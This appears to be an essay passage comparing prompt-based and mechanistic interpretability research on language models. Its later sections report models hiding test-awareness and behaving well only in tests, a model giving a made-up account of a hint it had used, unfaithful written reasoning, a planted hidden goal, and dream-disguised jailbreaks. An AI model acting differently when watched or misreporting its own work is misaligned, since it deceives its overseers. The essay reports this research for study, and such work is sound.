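On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 7 and 8 become 210° and 240°. They add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87, so a small error could change the answer. A second circle with k = 5 moves 150° per hour. Adding its scores to the first circle's gives the correct answer a total of 2 and any other answer at most 1. The trained network also combined several circles.

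Nobody could have worked out this method from a list of correct sums. Holtzman and Tan also cite later work showing that networks can learn different procedures for the same task, which a tester who sees only correct answers could not tell apart. They concede that mechanistic work is better at identifying such small differences in processing.

By Marr's definitions, however, Nanda's discovery concerns the algorithm more than its implementation, so mechanistic work seems to reach a higher level than Holtzman and Tan's scheme suggests. But Nanda explained one layer doing one task, and although later studies looked for similar methods in medium-sized language models, Holtzman and Tan consider the approach hard to scale up.

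### Words, vectors and interventions

Mechanistic explanations usually refer to directions in activation space or to circuits of connected components, while prompt scientists describe a model in ordinary language. Holtzman and Tan see a benefit in the "productive vagueness" of such descriptions. A researcher can ask a model to think step by step before anyone has defined exactly what that involves, and refine the idea later. Ordinary language is less precise, but Holtzman and Tan think careful experiments can make up for this.

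Both methods can establish causes. A mechanistic researcher may switch off an attention head and observe how the output changes, while a prompt scientist changes the input. Changing the input shows what the output depends on but not which internal steps connect the input to the output, and the work on repetition loops found different heads contributing to the same visible behavior.

Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompting works on models of any size and on complicated behavior, whereas mechanistic studies need precise hypotheses about the internals and have mostly explained simple, constrained behavior. They think the field overvalues faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the computation. The only completely faithful explanation is the full computation, which is no more helpful than the copied model in the 2023 paper.

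Their contrast between language and geometry has since become less sharp. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other means, including varying the prompts.

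Holtzman and Tan recommend something close to that combination. They compare prompting to behavioral psychology and mechanistic interpretability to cognitive neuroscience. In their proposal, prompting finds orderly anomalies and mechanistic researchers make them precise, which then suggests new prompts. They cite induction heads as a precedent, although the discoverers' account only partly supports this.

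### Sparse autoencoders

Holtzman and Tan are harsher about one mechanistic tool, the sparse autoencoder. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting an activation x as a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilding an approximation x̂ from the few that remain. A common version minimizes

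‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name the feature.

Holtzman and Tan say that the goal is to discover concepts nobody knew were in the model, as in exploratory prompting, but that a large body of evidence shows that the tool is unreliable. Some researchers in the field agree. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

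The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then gave them lower priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team found that when researchers already know what they are looking for, it is better to build a dataset for that purpose.

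But the DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, the same purpose for which Holtzman and Tan call them unreliable. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged several teams to find it. Most teams found it, and the winning team used a sparse autoencoder. The criticism is therefore stronger against sparse autoencoders as a complete account of a model's activations than as a way to find leads.

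The extra step may not always be necessary, either. The interpretability company Goodfire has argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing any such explanation by asking whether people learn more from it about what the model will do than they would from reading the prompt.

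### Which method makes the discoveries

Holtzman and Tan's boldest claim is that prompting first unlocked nearly every major capability of language models. They cite learning from examples, chain-of-thought reasoning and Constitutional AI. In chain-of-thought prompting, researchers raised models' math scores by showing them worked solutions, and later by just asking them to think step by step. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions.

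The claim is close to trivial if "unlocked" means "first observed", because people use language models by prompting them, so almost any new ability will first appear in response to a prompt. The claim is too strong if it means that prompting created the ability. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt came from training, and Constitutional AI changes a model's weights.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the most difficult case for the claim. Holtzman and Tan treat them as a prompting discovery built into training, and prompting did first show that writing out steps helps. But developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to make the models much better at choosing useful steps. Much of the ability therefore came from training, though prompting also provided a way to test the result.

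They add that such discoveries rarely came from theory. One of their examples is an exception. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective where GPT-4 would fail, then wrote prompts to check.

They also write that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". Nanda's modular-addition result is a clear counterexample, because he found the trigonometric method by studying the weights and told 80,000 Hours that it was unexpected. He also described work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, in which researchers extracted strategic concepts from the network and taught them to grandmasters who had been unable to solve the same problems. He knows of no other case of people learning superhuman knowledge from a model this way.

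These results show that mechanistic work can surprise the people doing it, but the surprises are mostly about how a model does something it was already known to do. Holtzman and Tan have a stronger case when they say that prompting is the usual way to find out what a model can do.

### Brittle prompts and changing models

A common objection to prompt science is that small, apparently meaningless changes to a prompt can change the answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model with little context uses whatever hints the wording contains, so its sensitivity is evidence about what it has learned. They imagine a model that has learned from its training data that a well-placed comma goes with correct mathematics. Researchers could study this sensitivity even though users would find it annoying.

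This is a good reply for experiments that vary the wording on purpose, but not for a conclusion drawn from a single wording, which may reflect the phrase more than the task.

Critics also compare the search for a better prompt to trying statistical tests until one gives a significant result. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model produces no answers without a prompt and a decoding method, so only the combination can be evaluated, and a better prompt reveals a real capability of that combination. But then failure with one prompt never proves that a model lacks an ability, as GPT-4's improvement on ciphers showed.

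Another worry is that findings about one model will not carry over to others. Holtzman and Tan point out that learning from examples and chain-of-thought prompting have worked across many large models, and they suggest comparing models to separate fundamental abilities from the quirks of one model. Broad techniques seem to carry over better than detailed regularities. McCoy and colleagues warned that their results might not hold even for other versions of GPT-4. The chat version seemed much better at reversing words than the version they tested. Later models also reacted to wrong labels differently than the models in the 2022 study did. Prompt scientists therefore have to repeat their studies as models change.

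### How mechanistic researchers have revised their aims

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) presents the field's aims as its own researchers see them. They want to understand the computations behind a network's abilities well enough to reach practical and scientific goals, and they link understanding to the ability to predict. To reverse engineer a network, researchers divide it into parts, describe what each part does and test those descriptions. They acknowledge that the field is far from doing this for large models, and that even the modular-addition network was understood only in retrospect.

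Nanda, a co-author, once hoped to understand nearly everything important in a model. He told 80,000 Hours that this ambition had not worked out well, and that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. He doubts that any other method could either. He still thinks partial understanding can be very useful, and compares the work to biology, where researchers know a great deal about organisms without understanding them completely.

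In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind made this change official. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail. The team also thinks that designing a careful experiment on activations takes about the same skill as precisely editing a prompt. It agrees with Holtzman and Tan on these points.

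Its main example, however, exposes a weakness in their case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition inside the model, using the difference between the activations for a contrasting pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. A prompt that looks like a test can therefore change the behavior it is meant to measure, although Holtzman and Tan, like the 2023 paper, say that language models have no observer effects. They are right that reading an output does not disturb the model.

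Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to work mainly toward a full understanding of neural networks and now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because it is concerned that outputs and written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

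## Predicting model capabilities and failures, 2025–2026

In his 2025 and 2026 talks, Holtzman discusses what it means for interpretability to be "predictive rather than mechanistic". His research group at Chicago, the Conceptualization Lab, calls this predictive interpretability and defines it as explaining large language models with weaker models that predict aspects of their behavior. The small statistical model of GPT-4's cipher results would be an example of this approach, which continues the 2023 work on metamodels.

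On its web page, the lab justifies settling for partial predictors with the philosopher of science William Wimsatt's view that human beings are limited and have to work with piecewise approximations of reality. By this reasoning, a rule that predicts one kind of failure is worth having even if nobody can fit it into a complete account of the model.

### Collecting cases before defining terms

In the abstract of *Articulating the Ineffable*, a November 2025 talk in Montreal, Holtzman describes the search for regularities in model outputs as "fieldwork" that needs a precise behavioral vocabulary to become a science. He wants researchers to ask what models consistently do, what they reliably miss, and how they take in and store new information. In announcing *Seeing Like a Language Model*, an April 2026 talk at Stanford, he said he would defend prompting and warn against formalizing concepts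 before researchers have done enough "stamp collecting", or gathering of cases.

Holtzman's 2026 warning against fixing definitions too early partly conflicts with the 2023 paper, which defined a behavior in terms of mutual information and description length before anyone had compiled a catalog of behaviors. The formula defines what a behavior is in general and how much it explains, but researchers still choose which features of the output to predict. The warning makes most sense for particular concepts such as copying, where an early definition could leave out the interesting cases. Still, a researcher who followed the 2026 advice would probably have left the formula out of the 2023 paper.

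Holtzman has also partly changed his mind about mechanistic interpretability. He writes on his homepage that he has often called it overrated. He thinks it is "very cool", but that the vast majority of students want to do it, while much of the field's insight comes from behavioral work. He says he is now returning to it, after being briefly excited about it and abandoning it in 2021. He is slowly becoming convinced that transformers are simpler than he thought, but that they don't match the kinds of explanation people were looking for. He wants to understand how a transformer passes information to itself through the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to.

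This is consistent with his advice to describe behavior first, since he always expected mechanistic work to follow. But it changes his estimate of how well that work might go, and he gives no evidence for the new estimate on the homepage. He also complains there that mechanistic researchers have become less ambitious, though their new pragmatism is close to what he and Tan had recommended.

### Failing to notice what is missing

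Holtzman's clearest recent example of a task models reliably fail is identifying missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), with Holtzman as senior author, gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the removed lines. A short conventional program can do this perfectly. The test has 4,302 items drawn from poems, number sequences, and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). About a tenth of the lines are missing, and the two versions together average 5,000 tokens.

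The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the listed lines that were really missing, with recall R, the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a tenth of the lines were missing, a model that repeated the whole original would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 about 18%.

| Model | Poetry | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
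|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 38.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Written reasoning helped only a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. The two models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per item on average, more than the documents contained. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were writing the document out again to find the gaps. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues propose that when several lines in a row are gone, a model can keep reproducing the original until it reaches a line that is still there, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting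 it.

The same models are very good at finding an odd sentence hidden in a long text, the "needle in a haystack" test. Mixtral has a perfect score on that test at a similar length. To check that the number of changes was not the problem, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset at the same rate as they had removed lines. They also tried putting the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever a line had been removed. On poetry, the three models they tested scored as follows:

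| Model | Lines removed | Lines removed, gaps marked | Foreign lines inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | about 99.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | about 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | about 99.5% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to how attention works. An attention head compares a query computed from the current token with a key computed from each earlier token, and draws information from the tokens whose keys match. A deleted line leaves no key in the edited copy, so the head has nothing there to attend to unless a marker is added.

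They tested this explanation only through the models' behavior, without examining their internals. The results of the marker experiment fit the explanation, but a marker also shows the model where each gap is and how many there are, which would help under almost any explanation. The insertion test isn't an exact counterpart to the omission test, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem by its content alone. Claude's score of 96% on numbers shows that a transformer can detect absences well in some material, perhaps because it can work out a gap in a regular sequence from the numbers on either side.

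Fu and colleagues call the marker result initial evidence for the attention explanation and ask for mechanistic studies of how attention is connected to the failure. *AbsenceBench* carries out the first half of Holtzman's program by finding a surprising regularity and varying the input to narrow down its cause. It leaves the second half to people who study model internals. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a later study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, is less careful and treats the attention explanation as confirmed.

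The scores are for models from early 2025 and can't be assumed to apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The clinical study suggests that omissions remain a problem for models used as judges. When a panel checked suspected errors in the notes, it confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An automated search for a better judging prompt produced one that had the judge go through a list of items, so that it checks whether each item is present instead of searching for what is missing.

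Holtzman is considering "absence blindness" as one of several abstractions for describing language models, according to *Ari Holtzman*, a profile by the Neubauer Collegium, a Chicago research institute. He might want to collect more cases before defining it, because *AbsenceBench* tests only for deleted lines, with the original alongside. Fu and colleagues point out that it leaves out subtler absences, such as a missing step in an argument or missing evidence. A model could solve the test and still overlook those. Fu and colleagues also tried only two prompts, and in that comparison Claude's poetry score fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the documents.

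Because of the failure, they doubt that models can be trusted to grade work against a list of requirements. They also see it as evidence that the abilities of language models have a different "shape" from human ones. They don't infer anything from it about deception or loss of control.

### Whether activations improve predictions

If explanations should predict a model's behavior, researchers can test tools for reading its internals by whether they help make such predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic using CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and runs experiments on it.

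In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function took a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then added min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

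CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags something unexpected.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. An independent judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

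Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to create questions with known answers about whether a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the answer as yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and as no if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The edits for which the answer was no were still plausible, because the agent had chosen to try them.

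Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each edit would work. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder of the kind used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. The target models were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B.

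None of the tools gave better predictions than reading the conversation. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors and with a reasoning model as the target. It also did not change after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The predictors took the tools' outputs into account. In the Gemma case, the natural language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the cause. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, which the predictor could usually see in the conversation anyway, but hardly ever connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6%.

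Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped find quirks trained into models in earlier contests. Such a quirk can stand out in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. They also reexamined four published case studies of the natural language autoencoder and found that, in each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. This weakens the case for using such tools to find leads, though four cases is a small sample.

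These results are good evidence for Holtzman's view that behavioral work yields much of the insight, and that researchers should show that a mechanistic tool adds something to it. They are weaker evidence against studying internals at all. CHIVE selects behaviors that someone can explain by editing a prompt, which favors predictors that read prompts. The study also tested only tools that read activations. It excluded tools that change activations, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess, and it did not test methods that study weights or circuits.

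Claude Opus 4.8, the successful predictor, is also not quite what the Chicago lab has in mind, because it is far stronger than the models it predicted and can forecast their behavior without making them easier for people to understand. In an experiment closer to the lab's idea, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that a model has privileged access to its own workings. An outside model of about the same size can apparently learn as much from behavioral data as the model itself can, and a simpler outside model would be a metamodel in Holtzman's sense.

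### Training a decoder on activations

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, took prediction as the goal of training itself. Working at the research group Transluce, they built a system in two parts to explain Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder turns the activation a at each token into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list without seeing the activation. The encoder computes

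a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here W_enc and b score 32,768 possible concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into numbers the decoder can use. Because the encoder does not receive the question as input, it has to pass on concepts useful for many questions.

Huang and colleagues first trained both parts on passages of web text. The decoder had to predict a passage's last 16 tokens from the concepts active in the 16 tokens before them. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its user, such as whether the user was employed.

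One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method tested stayed below 30%. In another test, the researchers asked Llama for a prime number far down the list, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a clever calculation it had made up. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often. It did best without the 16-concept limit, but removing that limit makes its answers harder for people to check.

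These results show that activations can contain information about a model's behavior that is missing from the model's own answers. They leave open whether decoding activations works better than careful reading, because Huang and colleagues did not compare their decoder with a strong model reading the same conversation. They compared it with Llama's own answers and with LatentQA, an earlier decoder without the concept list. In the prime number test, a strong model would have found the hint in the conversation itself. CHIVE did compare activation tools with such a reader, and their advantage disappeared, but it did not test this decoder.

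However, the decoder can suggest causes that would be hard to guess. For example, Llama often gives 9.11 as the larger number when comparing it with 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons associated with dates corrected the error, so there is also causal evidence for this explanation.

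The work uses model internals but judges explanations by what they predict, so it does not fit Holtzman's contrast between predictive and mechanistic approaches. The decoder is as large as Llama, so it does not meet the Chicago lab's condition that the explaining model be weaker than the model it explains. The short list of concepts keeps the explanations simple instead.

### Models that recognize a test

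A prediction based on observed behavior is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is studying it. Holtzman and his co-authors wrote in 2023 and again in 2025 that models have no observer effects. This is true in the sense that running a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. They cautioned in 2023 that a company may alter its model after a researcher reports a behavior, but that doesn't apply to a saved copy.

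A saved copy does not help when the model responds to signs of a test in the prompt, much as people in an experiment may act differently because they know someone is watching. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, misbehaved in Anthropic's tests only after researchers had weakened its recognition of tests, so a rule inferred from the original tests would have predicted no misbehavior.

Holtzman could reasonably treat test recognition as another behavior to describe, changing the prompt until it no longer looks like a test and measuring what happens. Finding such a prompt is harder when researchers do not know which details give the test away, or when the model's output does not mention being tested. Karvonen and colleagues name unspoken test recognition as a case with no clean experiment on the prompt. Anthropic uses activation tools for such cases in its safety reports, but Karvonen and colleagues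 conclude that causal claims based on these tools' reports are only suggestive evidence. The Sonnet 4.5 result is stronger because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect, which CHIVE did not allow.

When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the models' written reasoning. The reasoning was sometimes unfaithful, meaning it misrepresented what led to the answer.

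The lesson for Holtzman's program is to treat a model's actions and its account of them as different kinds of behavior, and to study both. A metamodel fitted only to the accounts could predict the actions badly.
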